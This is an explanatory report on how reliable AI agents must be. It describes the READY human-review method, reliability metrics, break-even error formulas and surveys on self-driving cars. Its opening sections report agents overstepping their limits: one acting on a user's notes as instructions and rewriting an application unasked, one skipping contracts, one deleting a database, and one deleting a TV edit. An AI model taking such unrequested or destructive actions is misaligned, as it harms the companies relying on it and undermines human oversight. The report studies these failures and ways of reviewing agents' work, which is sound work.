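A year later, SaaStr had two more failures in a single week, both involving Anthropic's model Fable. In one, the model found Lemkin's rough notes in his online files, treated them as instructions and rewrote an application's formula for matching executives with employers. In the other, it skipped contracts that might not be sales contracts, although SaaStr used the system only for sales contracts, and a real deal went unprocessed. Nobody had asked for either change, and Lemkin discovered the first by chance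 when a message appeared on his screen.

In response, Lemkin disconnected the model from his files and from Replit and went back to copying text between them by hand, but he kept the agents. "We can take more risk than a bank can", he wrote, but not that much with 450,000 people's trust at stake. SaaStr's limit is clearer since the failures, in that it accepts agents that make unrequested decisions but not a combination of connections that lets one change a live product without anyone knowing.

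Other companies don't seem to have learned from Replit's experience. In October 2026, an unsupervised agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted the finished edit of a television series weeks before its release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*). Error rates can't be calculated from these cases because nobody has published how many tasks the agents completed without trouble.

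### Amazon's disputed outages

In December 2025, an incident involving Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, interrupted a service that shows Amazon's cloud customers their spending. Amazon attributed it to "user error", specifically badly configured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool. The interruption affected one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon nevertheless made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

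According to a Financial Times report summarized by The Decoder, Amazon had given its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them. The engineers could make changes without a second person's approval, which Amazon would normally require. This is compatible with Amazon's explanation of "user error", since people had set the permissions. But it makes Amazon's new rule a better guide to its tolerance than that explanation. The company began requiring a second person's approval after one nearly harmless incident.

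A larger dispute followed in March 2026, when Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in a week, one of which kept customers from checking out for about six hours. According to the Financial Times, as cited in Fortune (2026), an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone removed the reference before the meeting about them. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, and that its cause was unrelated to AI. A separate Fortune (2026) article covers reports that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes, a rule Amazon denies introducing.

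Companies decide for themselves what counts as an agent error, so outsiders can't settle disputes about it. If an engineer accepts an agent's bad change, the company can record an agent error, a human error or a failure of access control. A company that always chose one of the last two would have a recorded agent error rate of zero, however many outages its agents contributed to. California's disengagement counts for self-driving cars had the same weakness, because companies chose which events to count.

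### What executives and contracts specify

In December 2025, Fortune asked a panel of executives about agents' margin for error. None of the answers that Gerut (2025) reports in *The race to deploy an AI workforce faces one important trust gap* includes a number. Rakesh Jain of Mass General Brigham, a hospital group, said that doctors must validate everything before anyone acts on it. Chandhu Nair of Lowe's, a home improvement chain, said that systems make mistakes just as people do, and that being able to explain them and recover is "equally important".

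The two positions suit the tasks the companies delegate. Lowe's has given each of its 250,000 shop staff an AI assistant that answers questions about products, and a customer who buys the wrong paint can return it. A hospital often can't undo a wrong treatment. Nair's emphasis on recovery also makes sense for office work in general. If staff can reverse each error in a minute, twenty errors a day take 20 minutes to fix, while one deleted archive a year could take months to recover from.

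Kathleen Peters of Experian, a credit-reporting company, said that executives want to know what they can fall back on when an agent fails, and predicted that "something bad is going to happen". Dev Rishi of Rubrik, a security company, had met executives from 180 companies. About half of the companies were still experimenting, 13% were expanding their use of agents across the business, and none had reached what he considers full autonomy. He named security and governance as the main obstacle, though Rubrik sells products that address it.

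Companies could write the error rates they tolerate into contracts. Software suppliers commonly promise that a service will be available for some percentage of each month, such as 99.9%, but that promise doesn't limit how often an agent is wrong. A contract on errors would also have to define a wrong answer, specify who checks the answers, and set a remedy. Companies rarely publish the contracts they negotiate for agents, so outsiders can't tell how many include a maximum error rate.

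Some suppliers charge only when the agent succeeds. Intercom has charged 99 cents for each conversation that its customer-service agent, Fin, resolves. A conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Under this pricing, Intercom earns nothing when Fin fails to resolve a conversation, but there is no limit on how often Fin can fail, and a wrong answer can count as a success. If Fin resolved 6,000 conversations in a month by this definition, but 5% of those customers left believing a wrong answer, Intercom's client would pay $5,940, including $297 for 300 errors that neither company had noticed.

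### Choice, ignorance or pressure

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, but this works only if people know what they are getting and could have chosen something else. Neither condition clearly holds for companies that use agents.

Many companies don't know how often their agents make errors, so they haven't chosen to accept a particular error rate. Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no benchmark, and only 39% of surveyed teams had compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the same job. The teams also used other evidence, such as user feedback and trials of two versions side by side, but user feedback misses errors that users don't notice. SaaStr had no record of either of its unauthorized changes. Sharma (2026) writes in *The AI risk that few organizations are governing* that few companies can say how many agents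 have access to their financial systems. He is an executive at the consultancy EY, which has an interest in companies worrying about this, but his claim fits the other evidence.

Pressure to adopt agents makes it even harder to infer what people tolerate from what they accept. The Financial Times reported in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked whether they did. Some employees remained sceptical because of the risk of error. If one of them accepts an agent's change to meet the target, the decision reflects management's tolerance more than the engineer's. Management may in turn be worried about competitors. A company that accepts more errors to keep up with its rivals still accepts them, and its customers suffer the same outages. But it might welcome a common limit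 that a company acting from preference would resist.

Deliberate choice explains some of the evidence. The teams in the survey gave agents read-only access on purpose, and SaaStr automated its invoices but kept a human in charge of mass mailings. Such differences within one company are more informative than its overall level of caution, because the company makes both decisions with the same competitors and much the same knowledge.

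A company's conduct after a failure is also better evidence of its tolerance than its conduct before. When SaaStr first used Replit, it didn't know that testing and live use shared a database, so its choice was weak evidence that it would tolerate losing one. It returned to Replit knowing what could happen. Other companies could learn their risks without waiting for an accident by planting known errors in their agents' work, as Anthropic did with its testers, and counting how many their reviewers miss. If a company learned that its staff caught one dangerous command in seven and left its rules unchanged, outsiders could fairly conclude that it tolerates that miss rate.

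## Setting a reliability target for an agent and its human reviewers

A company that knows how often its agent errs, and how many of those errors its reviewers miss, can work out how many will reach customers. That number and the cost of review matter more to the decision to deploy than the agent's own accuracy. Suppose an agent gets 20 invoices in 100 wrong, but a clerk catches 19 of the errors by checking the 25 invoices the agent marks as doubtful. One bad invoice goes out. Another agent gets only five wrong but marks none as doubtful, so the company must either send out five bad invoices or pay the clerk to check all 100.

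Chatrath and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI data company Scale AI, turned this reasoning into a procedure in September 2026. They call it READY, short for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment.

### Choosing an oversight policy

An organization that uses READY takes five steps:

1. It defines success for one kind of work. The definition can cover how the agent worked as well as its answer, for instance by requiring it to cite the right records.
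2. It sets a target reliability, which is the share of cases that the agent and its reviewers together must get right.
3. It lists the oversight policies it would consider. An oversight policy is a rule that says which outputs a person reviews, such as every case in which the agent states a confidence below 85%.
4. It runs the agent on sample cases and picks the cheapest policy that meets the target.
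5. It freezes that policy and tests it on cases it has held back. The policy qualifies only if the lower end of the confidence interval reaches the target.

An organization whose policy fails the last step needs new cases to test a revised policy, for much the same reason that IDx had to set its pass mark before testing its eye-screening device.

In symbols, π is an oversight policy, C(π) is its average cost per case, R(π) is the share of cases that end up right, and Y is the target. The organization chooses the π that

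minimizes C(π), subject to R(π) ≥ Y and, optionally, ρ(L(π)) ≤ B

The rule selects the cheapest policy that gets at least Y of the cases right. The optional condition limits severe losses, because without it a misspelled name and a fatal dose each count as one failure. L is the loss a case causes, ρ summarizes the worst losses, for example by averaging them over the worst 1% of cases, and B is the most the organization will tolerate.

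The severe-loss limit is hard to check because the worst 1% of a 375-case test is fewer than four cases. Chatrath and colleagues say that an organization in this position should report insufficient evidence and leave the limit unchanged. They don't apply such a limit in their own study.

When people review only finished work, R has a simple form. If the organization accepts a share *c* of cases without review, the agent is right in a share *a* of those, and reviewers get a share *h* of the rest right, then:

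R = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

The agent finishes its work before anyone decides whether to review it, so running the agent costs the same under every review policy. If each review costs the same, the cheapest policy is the one that sends the fewest cases to a person.

### Two agents with the same accuracy

Chatrath and colleagues tested READY on 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patient records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent answered yes, no, or one of two versions of "can't tell", and stated its confidence as a percentage. Cases where its confidence fell below a threshold would go to a clinician.

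The researchers chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. For a 76% target, they looked for a threshold that reached 81% on the first half, because a threshold that only just passes on the cases used to choose it will often fail on new ones. They assumed that reviewers would get 90% of their cases right, rather than having clinicians review any.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
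|---|---|---|
| Right without any review (first half) | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Sent to review (second half) | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Right among cases accepted without review | about 78% | about 84% |
| Right after review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lower end of the confidence interval | 79.7% | 82.6% |

A hospital using GPT-5.4 would do a third more reviewing than one using Sonnet 5 and still end up with about 17 errors in 100 cases instead of 14.

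The difference comes from the confidence estimates. When one of Sonnet 5's right answers and one of its wrong answers are picked at random, the right answer has the higher stated confidence about 68% of the time. The figure for GPT-5.4 is 60%, and chance would give 50%.

For example, suppose agents A and B each get 70 of 100 cases right. A hospital reviews the 40 cases in which each agent is least confident, and its reviewers get 36 of those 40 right. Agent A tends to be unsure when it is wrong, so 20 of its 30 errors are among the reviewed cases. Agent B's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, so its reviewed cases have the same error rate as the rest and contain only 12 errors.

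| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted without review | 60 | 60 |
| Right among those accepted | 50 | 42 |
| Right among the 40 reviewed | 36 | 36 |
| Right in total | 86 | 78 |

To get 86 cases right with Agent B, the hospital would have to review 80 cases, twice as many as with Agent A. At $20 a review, this would cost $1,600 instead of $800.

By the same arithmetic, a hospital that picked cases for review at random would have to review about 48 in 100 from either GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 5 to get 81% right. Picking them by the agent's stated confidence reduces that number by roughly nine for GPT-5.4 and 19 for Sonnet 5.

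Comparisons at a single target can be misleading, though, because some systems state only a few different confidence percentages, which leaves few thresholds to choose from. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five, and the only one that met the 76% target sent every case to a clinician. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the same accuracy as MiniMax-M3 and better confidence estimates, yet it needed review on 62% of cases, compared with 34% for MiniMax-M3, because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points. This problem does not change the comparison between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, since Sonnet 5 had both less review and fewer errors.

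An agent's verdict, as well as its confidence, can help decide which cases to review. Chatrath and colleagues tried sending every "can't tell" verdict to review, whatever its confidence. Across all the targets they tried, reviewers needed to see slightly fewer cases on average (49%, against 53% without the rule), because agents were right in only about half of those verdicts. The researchers had expected the rule to waste clinicians' time.

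### Who chose 76%, and what more would cost

Chatrath and colleagues chose the 76% target themselves and call it "representative". They don't derive it from harm to patients or any hospital's requirements. The target is convenient for a demonstration because it is just above the 75.7% that the three most accurate systems achieved alone, so every system needed some review to reach it.

A hospital might well want a target higher than 76%. The study assumes that clinicians who reviewed every case would get 90% right, so a hospital that settles for 76% accepts up to 14 extra errors per 100 cases in return for less work. That may be sensible for an audit that looks for patterns across thousands of old records, but reckless for one that decides who gets treatment.

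Higher targets quickly become expensive. The table gives the share of cases sent to review at three targets.

| System | 71% target | 76% target | 80% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 22% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 30% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% (did not qualify) | 39% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 38% | 38% | 100% |

Once the target reaches 85%, every system sends more than 90% of its cases to review. Some of this steep rise comes from the method. With the five-point margin, an 85% target requires a threshold that yields 90% accuracy, which is what the reviewers would achieve by handling every case themselves.

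The margin is still worth having, because across all the targets, 95% of the policies passed the final test with it and only 46% would have passed without it. GLM-5.2 failed even with the margin. It sent just 11% of cases to review and got 76.2% right in the second half. A hospital that looked only at that best estimate would have approved it, but the lower end of its interval was 72.5%.

An organization could also set its target by comparing the cost of an error with the cost of the reviews needed to prevent it. This would give a reason for the target, which calling it "representative" doesn't. Raising Sonnet 5's target from 76% to 80% adds 12 reviews per 100 cases and removes about 2.5 errors, or roughly one error for every five extra reviews. If a review costs $20, the higher target is worth paying for if an average error does more than $100 of harm.

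The definition of success can matter as much as the target. In 22% of all runs, the agent made a serious procedural mistake, sometimes while reaching the right verdict. When those runs were counted as failures, the human review needed to meet a 76% target rose to 42% for Sonnet 5 and 47% for GPT-5.4. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, it rose from 38% to 100%.

### When the reviewers are wrong

All of these results assume that reviewers get 90% of their cases right. Reviewing a case helps only to the extent that the reviewer does better than the agent would have, so less accurate reviewers have to check more cases to reach the same target. If reviewers got 80% right, they would have to check 69% of GPT-5.4's cases to reach the 76% target, and they would have to check every case for nine of the 16 systems.

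Once an organization has fixed its policy, it can calculate the minimum share of cases its reviewers must get right for the policy to qualify. That minimum is 68% for Sonnet 5's policy and about 81% for GPT-5.4's. These are probably the most useful numbers in the study, because a hospital can check its own staff against them.

Real reviewers may well fall short of 90%. They see the cases that the agent found hardest, which may also be hard for people, and they may defer to the agent's answer. Reviewers who approved everything would leave the system at the agent's own 73%, below the target, however many cases they reviewed. Anthropic's testers refused fewer than one in seven of the dangerous commands that the company had planted among routine ones. The confidence intervals in the READY study don't include uncertainty about reviewers, so the "qualified" rating depends on reviewers being as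 good as the researchers assumed.

Reviewers' judgments also affect the measured error rate. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied 2,611 interviews conducted by a deployed AI interviewer and had to correct the scores for differences between raters. Without such a correction, a company that replaced a strict reviewer with a lenient one could conclude that its agent had improved.

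### Four kinds of reliability

The READY study gave each agent one attempt at each case. A hospital that repeated an audit the next day might get a different verdict, and a change in how someone worded the question might have the same effect. Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, designed 12 measurements to capture such problems, in four groups:

| Dimension | What the researchers measured |
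|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources |
| Robustness | How far accuracy falls when tools fail, data formats change or somebody rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm it does when it breaks one |

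Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, running every task five times. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the others contained mistakes.

Most models still performed well when the researchers made tools time out or return errors. Their performance varied much more when the researchers reworded the instructions, which is a more serious weakness for a company whose customers phrase their requests differently.

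The predictability results matter for READY, which worked in the clinical study because the agents' confidence carried some information about whether they were right. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at separating successes from failures. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, found the same in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, where five OpenAI models tried to reproduce the results of scientific papers. The models succeeded in 93% of runs, but their average stated confidence was 32%. A threshold can correct for underconfidence if the agent is less confident when it is wrong, but these models weren't. Reviewing their least confident work would therefore catch about as many errors as reviewing the same number of runs chosen at random.

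### Five successes in a row

Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and then average over tasks. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time:

(2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.6² = 0.36

The score is 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if half succeed and half fail. (An earlier version of the formula mistakenly gave 0 to any task on which the runs disagreed at all, as Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains.)

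A company may care more about the chance that an agent succeeds every time, for example when five customers ask for the same refund. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time and the attempts are independent, that chance is 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, just as errors compound over the steps of a task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) contrasts this measure with the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, which here is 99.97%. The second measure suits a programmer who can test five drafts and keep the one that works, but not a company handling refunds, because one correct refund doesn't help a customer who got the wrong one.

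The figures 0.36 and 0.33 are close only by coincidence, as other agents show.

| Agent | Average success | Five successes in a row | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 80% of the time on every task | 80% | 33% | 0.36 |
| Always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| Succeeds 20% of the time on every task | 20% | 0.03% | 0.36 |
| Always fails | 0% | 0% | 1 |

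The two agents with 80% average success would get the same score on an ordinary leaderboard. But a company could find out which tasks the consistent agent fails and give those to people, while the other agent might fail on any task.

An agent can score high for consistency while failing most of its tasks. In the Princeton University tracker's averages over both benchmarks, the least accurate model succeeds on 17% of tasks and scores 0.80 for consistency of outcomes, almost the same as the 0.81 scored by a model that succeeds on 79%.

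Five runs also often make an erratic agent look more consistent than it is. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would have an average consistency score of about 0.49 over many five-run tests, instead of its true value of 0.36. An agent that succeeds half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0.

Consistency isn't always desirable, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. People who use an agent to brainstorm don't want the same ideas every time.

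### Why severity stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score, but leave safety out so that the average doesn't hide rare catastrophes. Including safety could raise a dangerous agent's score. Suppose an agent scores 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions and does the worst kind of harm in 1% of tasks. Its safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99, which would raise its average from 0.80 to about 0.85. All 15 models on the tracker score higher on safety than on overall reliability, so including safety would raise all their scores.

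The researchers recommend treating safety as a hard constraint instead. READY's optional limit on severe losses serves the same purpose. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, supports this approach, noting that most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. It also adds two dimensions, recoverability and governability, for agents that act on outside systems or keep a memory. Recoverability matters in cases like the one where Replit's agent deleted a database.

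Safety can be hard to measure even when it is reported separately. The newest models broke fewer of τ-bench's rules than older ones, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. But the test had only 26 tasks, each run five times. By the rule of three, a model with no severe violations in 130 independent runs could still commit one in about 2% of tasks, and repeated runs of the same task aren't independent. An older AI model, GPT-4o, also identified the violations and rated their severity.

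### Whether reliability has caught up

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where tasks are more open-ended.

Across the 15 models, average accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% and overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87, but the two scales aren't comparable. The size of this gap partly reflects how the researchers built the reliability score. Robustness makes up a third of it and has little room to rise, because every model already scores at least 0.84. Predictability varies far more, from 0.43 to 0.84, and some of that variation comes from accuracy, since it is easier to predict the result of a task that nearly always succeeds.

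Comparing each new model with its predecessor avoids most of this problem and still supports the finding. The final version of the study, published in 2026, added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All four were clearly more accurate than earlier models. According to the tracker, they were slightly more reliable on τ-bench, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA.

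Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate attention until accuracy is nearly perfect, a level agents hadn't reached on realistic tasks. They were answering the objection that a model that never fails is automatically consistent. Among the five models Nadgir and colleagues tested, which ranged from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the most accurate was also the most consistent, which suggests that consistency improves as accuracy approaches that level. The sample is small, but the consistency formula predicts the same pattern, since a task that succeeds 98% of the time scores 0.92. More accurate models may therefore become consistent on tasks they almost always complete, while their confidence remains useless for finding the last few errors.

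As of late November 2026, the newest model on the tracker dated from May, so the tracker doesn't show whether the latest models have closed the gap.

Organizations that test their own agents also face the problem of outdated evidence. READY requires a new set of runs after any material change to the agent, its tools or the kind of cases it handles. Zhang and Esposito found that their AI interviewer's reliability also changed between logged updates. They estimate that after about five weeks, the uncertainty about its current reliability was as large as the biggest change they had observed from any update. The estimate is imprecise and covers a single agent, but a company that tests only once a year is probably waiting too long.

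## Why the thresholds differ

Some thresholds differ because some errors are more harmful than others. A mistaken refund, for example, does much less harm than giving a patient the wrong drug. Other differences depend on who bears the risk, how people react to machines, who pays for mistakes and what an organization can measure. Each explanation applies only in some industries.

### A break-even limit

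The economic explanation is that an organization deploys an agent when the benefit exceeds the expected harm. A simple model, with invented figures, shows how far apart this alone can push two limits. It uses five quantities:

- *b*, the benefit of giving one task to the agent, such as the saving in staff time
- *e*, the agent's error rate per task
- *c*, the chance that somebody catches an error before it does harm
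- *L*, the average loss from an error that nobody catches
- *h*, the rate of uncaught errors by whoever did the job before

The agent adds *e*(1 − *c*) uncaught errors per task and removes *h*. Deploying it is worthwhile if:

*b* > [*e*(1 − *c*) − *h*] × *L*

The highest error rate at which the agent breaks even is therefore:

*e*\* = (*h* + *b*/*L*) / (1 − *c*)

| | Refund agent | Prescribing agent |
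|---|---|---|
| Benefit per task (*b*) | $3 | $30 |
| Loss per uncaught error (*L*) | $50 | $300,000 |
| Predecessor's uncaught errors (*h*) | 2% | 0.01% |
| Chance of catching an error (*c*) | 50% | 50% |
| Break-even error rate (*e*\*) | 16% | 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500 |

For the refund agent, the highest tolerable error rate is (0.02 + 0.06) / 0.5 = 0.16. The shop can tolerate an error rate 400 times as high as the clinic can, although both apply the same rule.

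The formula also suggests why some industries compare machines with people and others rarely do. The refund agent's limit depends mostly on *b*/*L*, the benefit divided by the loss, so the shop doesn't need to know much about its clerks' mistakes. As the loss grows, *b*/*L* shrinks toward zero, and the limit depends mostly on the predecessor's error rate. If an uncaught prescribing error cost $30 million, the limit would be about 1 in 5,000, nearly all of it from the doctors' own error rate. The agent could then let through hardly more errors than the doctors did, which is roughly the standard that regulators apply to self-driving cars.

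The formula doesn't explain aviation's threshold. Suppose an hour of flight is worth $7,500 more to 150 passengers and their airline combined than it costs, and a crash would kill all 150, a loss of $12 million per person. If the alternative is not to fly and nobody can catch the error, the acceptable rate under the formula is one catastrophe in 240,000 hours. Aviation regulators designed their rules around one catastrophe in ten million hours from all of an aircraft's systems combined, which is about 40 times stricter.

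Thresholds differ because break-even, the point at which an agent does as much harm as good, is only the loosest limit that makes sense. An organization that can cut errors cheaply should cut them well below that point, as British employers must under the duty to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Airlines, for example, can spread the cost of a better design over millions of flights.

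Companies also can't apply the formula without knowing *e*, and most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no benchmark to measure it.

### Severity, reversibility and scale

Severity affects the limit through *L*, but an average loss doesn't show whether a single error could cause a loss that the organization couldn't survive. A thousand wrong refunds of $50 and one lawsuit for $50,000 cost the same, yet a small shop might absorb the refunds over a year and go bankrupt over the lawsuit. Unlike a large retailer, the shop has good reason to set a stricter limit on errors that could lead to such a lawsuit than their expected cost implies.

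An error does less damage if it can be reversed. If the shop recovers enough wrong refunds to cut the average loss from $50 to $20, the refund agent's limit rises from 16% to 34%. SaaStr's rules follow this logic, since the company can correct an invoice but can't recall an email from 450,000 people. An error is reversible only if somebody notices it in time. If the company overwrites a backup every week, it can't use that backup to fix a mistake it finds after a month.

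A widely used system should meet a stricter error limit, as many people assume, but mainly because its maker can afford to meet it. The break-even formula doesn't directly require a lower error rate at larger scale, because a system that handles more tasks does more good as well as more harm. However, one improvement benefits every user, so it is worth more in a widely used system. Suppose the prescribing agent handles a million renewals a year at its break-even rate. It makes 400 errors, half of them uncaught, which cost $60 million. A $1 million improvement that halves the error rate saves $30 million a year. At a clinic with 1,000 renewals a year, the same improvement would save $30,000.

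### When every copy fails at once

Human mistakes are scattered, but copies of one system can all make the same mistake on the same day. Suppose 1,000 clinics each have a 1% chance every year of a bad week in which ten patients are harmed. If the causes are independent, about 100 patients are harmed each year, and more than 20 clinics have a bad week in the same year less than once every 500 years. If the clinics instead all use the same software, and each year has a 1% chance of a faulty update that gives every clinic its bad week at once, the average is still 100 patients a year. But no patients are harmed in most years, and 10,000 are harmed in a year with a faulty update.

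Using copies of one program instead of 1,000 doctors is worse if harm grows faster than the number of patients affected, for instance because hospitals can't treat 10,000 extra people in a week. But engineers can correct every copy of a program overnight, which nobody can do with 1,000 doctors.

This justifies treating machines differently from people, but not necessarily demanding a lower average error rate. If faulty updates were half as likely, each one would still expose 10,000 patients. Releasing each update to ten clinics first would probably limit the harm to 100 patients, if the fault shows up quickly. Few of the limits on autonomous agents, whether for cars, diagnostic devices or software, cover how many copies may be updated at once.

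### Voluntary and involuntary risk

The ethical explanation is that limits should be stricter when the people exposed to a risk haven't agreed to it or don't benefit from it. Starr's *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the best-known attempt to measure this difference, compared deaths per hour of exposure with an activity's benefits, estimated from what people spent on it or what it added to their incomes. Starr concluded that, for similar benefits, people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones, such as electricity generation.

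Starr assumed that society had already found acceptable balances of risk and benefit by trial and error. Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2019) used related reasoning to derive acceptable risks for automated driving from the risks people accept in other fields.

Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) challenged that assumption by asking 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters and their spouses, to judge 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally considered the current risks too high. *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, by Liu, Wang and Vincent, reports that people in this survey and a later replication wanted the risk from motor vehicles to be five to eight times lower. People may therefore put up with death rates that they don't find acceptable.

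In *Facts and Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein also doubted that people object to involuntary risk as such. Involuntary risks often can kill many people at once or fall on people who gain nothing from them, and these features may explain most of the aversion.

Existing limits partly support the ethical explanation. British guidelines allow ten times as much risk for workers, who are paid and have some choice, as for members of the public. This difference is in the same direction as Starr's but not the same size. A person who takes an eye test also benefits from it, which makes the missed cases easier to defend.

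The tendency to set stricter limits on risks people haven't chosen is much weaker on the roads. Unlike a taxi's passengers, pedestrians don't choose the risk it poses to them, and they account for nearly a fifth of American road deaths. Yet no regulator holds cars to a limit 1,000 times stricter for pedestrians than for passengers.

Consent doesn't explain the limits for frontier AI. Nobody has asked the people who might die in an AI-assisted pandemic to accept the risk, and many of them don't use the models. If consent determined the limits, these would be the strictest of all. That lack of consent is a good reason for a strict limit, but developers have published no maximum acceptable probability of such a pandemic.

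### How much safer people want cars to be

Public opinion might explain why regulators hold machines to higher standards than people. Liu and colleagues asked 1,048 people in South Korea and China how acceptable they found various rates of death, injury and damage on the roads. Half considered human-driven cars, and half considered self-driving ones. Liu and colleagues then compared the risks that the two groups found equally acceptable. In both countries, people implicitly wanted self-driving cars to be about four to five times as safe in terms of deaths. For injuries, the ratio was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China.

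An earlier analysis found that self-driving vehicles must be four to five times as safe as human drivers to win the same level of public acceptance. Insurance Journal (2018) overstated this finding when it reported that the public won't accept the vehicles below that ratio, since some people will accept them at equal safety.

The answers also imply that people don't accept the current risk of ordinary traffic. Half of the Korean participants would accept one death a year per 100,000 people from human-driven cars, but the actual rate was more than eight times as high. In China, the actual rate was about 90 times what half of the participants would accept. People in both countries keep driving, so a regulator can't simply copy their answers into law.

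Americans set demanding limits too. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, surveyed 1,745 people and found that only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. One reason is that people compare the car with their own driving. The median participant thought 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did.

Drivers who say they are safer than average may be right, because a few terrible drivers raise the average crash rate and most people can be safer than that. But only half can be safer than the median driver. In a second survey of 896 people, Shariff and colleagues asked participants to rank themselves instead, and half placed themselves at or above the 76th percentile. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, also found that most American drivers wanted self-driving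 cars to be safer than they believed they were themselves, even just to be allowed on public roads.

Overconfidence is at most part of the explanation. In a third study, Shariff and colleagues told half of 1,925 participants that people tend to overrate themselves. Those participants lowered their estimates of their own driving by 12 percentile points and accepted less skilled human drivers, but the safety they demanded of self-driving cars didn't change significantly. On average, participants wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

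More recent British results are less discouraging. DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports that 37% of respondents would use a car as safe as a competent and careful driver, 57% would use one slightly safer, and about three-quarters would use one much safer. In a survey from February 2025, support for introducing the cars widely almost doubled when the expected result was 10% fewer deaths and serious injuries rather than no change. The British and American surveys asked different questions, so the results don't show that opinion has changed, but they suggest that modest improvements can matter to people.

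Waymo's record allows a rough test of whether people would accept driverless cars that are as safe as they tell researchers they want. An 85% reduction in serious-injury crashes makes its cars more than six times as safe by that measure, above the four to five times that people asked for. Yet in a 2026 survey reported in UC San Diego's *Americans Don't Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash*, over 60% of American respondents expected to stay out of driverless cars, either probably or definitely. Many may not know Waymo's record, and deaths may worry them more than injuries. But 85% also expected the cars to destroy jobs in ride-hailing and delivery, and reducing crashes further would not address that objection.

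Pointing out how badly people drive may not help win support for AI drivers. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, analysed a national American survey and found that people who worried about local driving were slightly more favourable to AI drivers in one respect, but less enthusiastic about AI in general. The two differences almost cancelled out. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't show that worry caused either one.

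### Losing confidence after a mistake

People also give up on a machine faster than on a person. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with a total of 2,367 participants. In one, participants used details from business students' applications to predict how well the students would do. Some first saw 15 of a statistical model's predictions alongside the correct answers. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's.

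The model was more accurate in every experiment, but people who had seen it at work were less likely to choose it. This was true even of people who had seen it outperform them, though in one of the smaller experiments that result could have been due to chance. In the first experiment, watching the model lowered people's confidence in it from about 3.0 to 2.5 on a five-point scale. Their own errors, which were larger, didn't significantly lower their confidence in themselves.

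Later work complicates this finding. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) told 594 people about a college admissions test in which either an officer or an algorithm had failed to spot 16 of 30 students who would drop out. They also varied which method they described as the one colleges normally used. The table gives the share of people who still recommended the method that had made the errors.

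| Normal method | Officer made the errors | Algorithm made the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Officers | 55% | 11% |
| Algorithms | 18% | 19% |

People forgave officers and rejected the algorithm when using officers was normal, but officers lost this advantage when using algorithms was normal. People still rated the algorithm's errors as more serious, but by a smaller margin. A second experiment with 605 people found a similar change in these ratings. People may therefore become somewhat less strict with machines as machines become ordinary. However, the scenarios were fictional, and a missed dropout is less upsetting than a road death.

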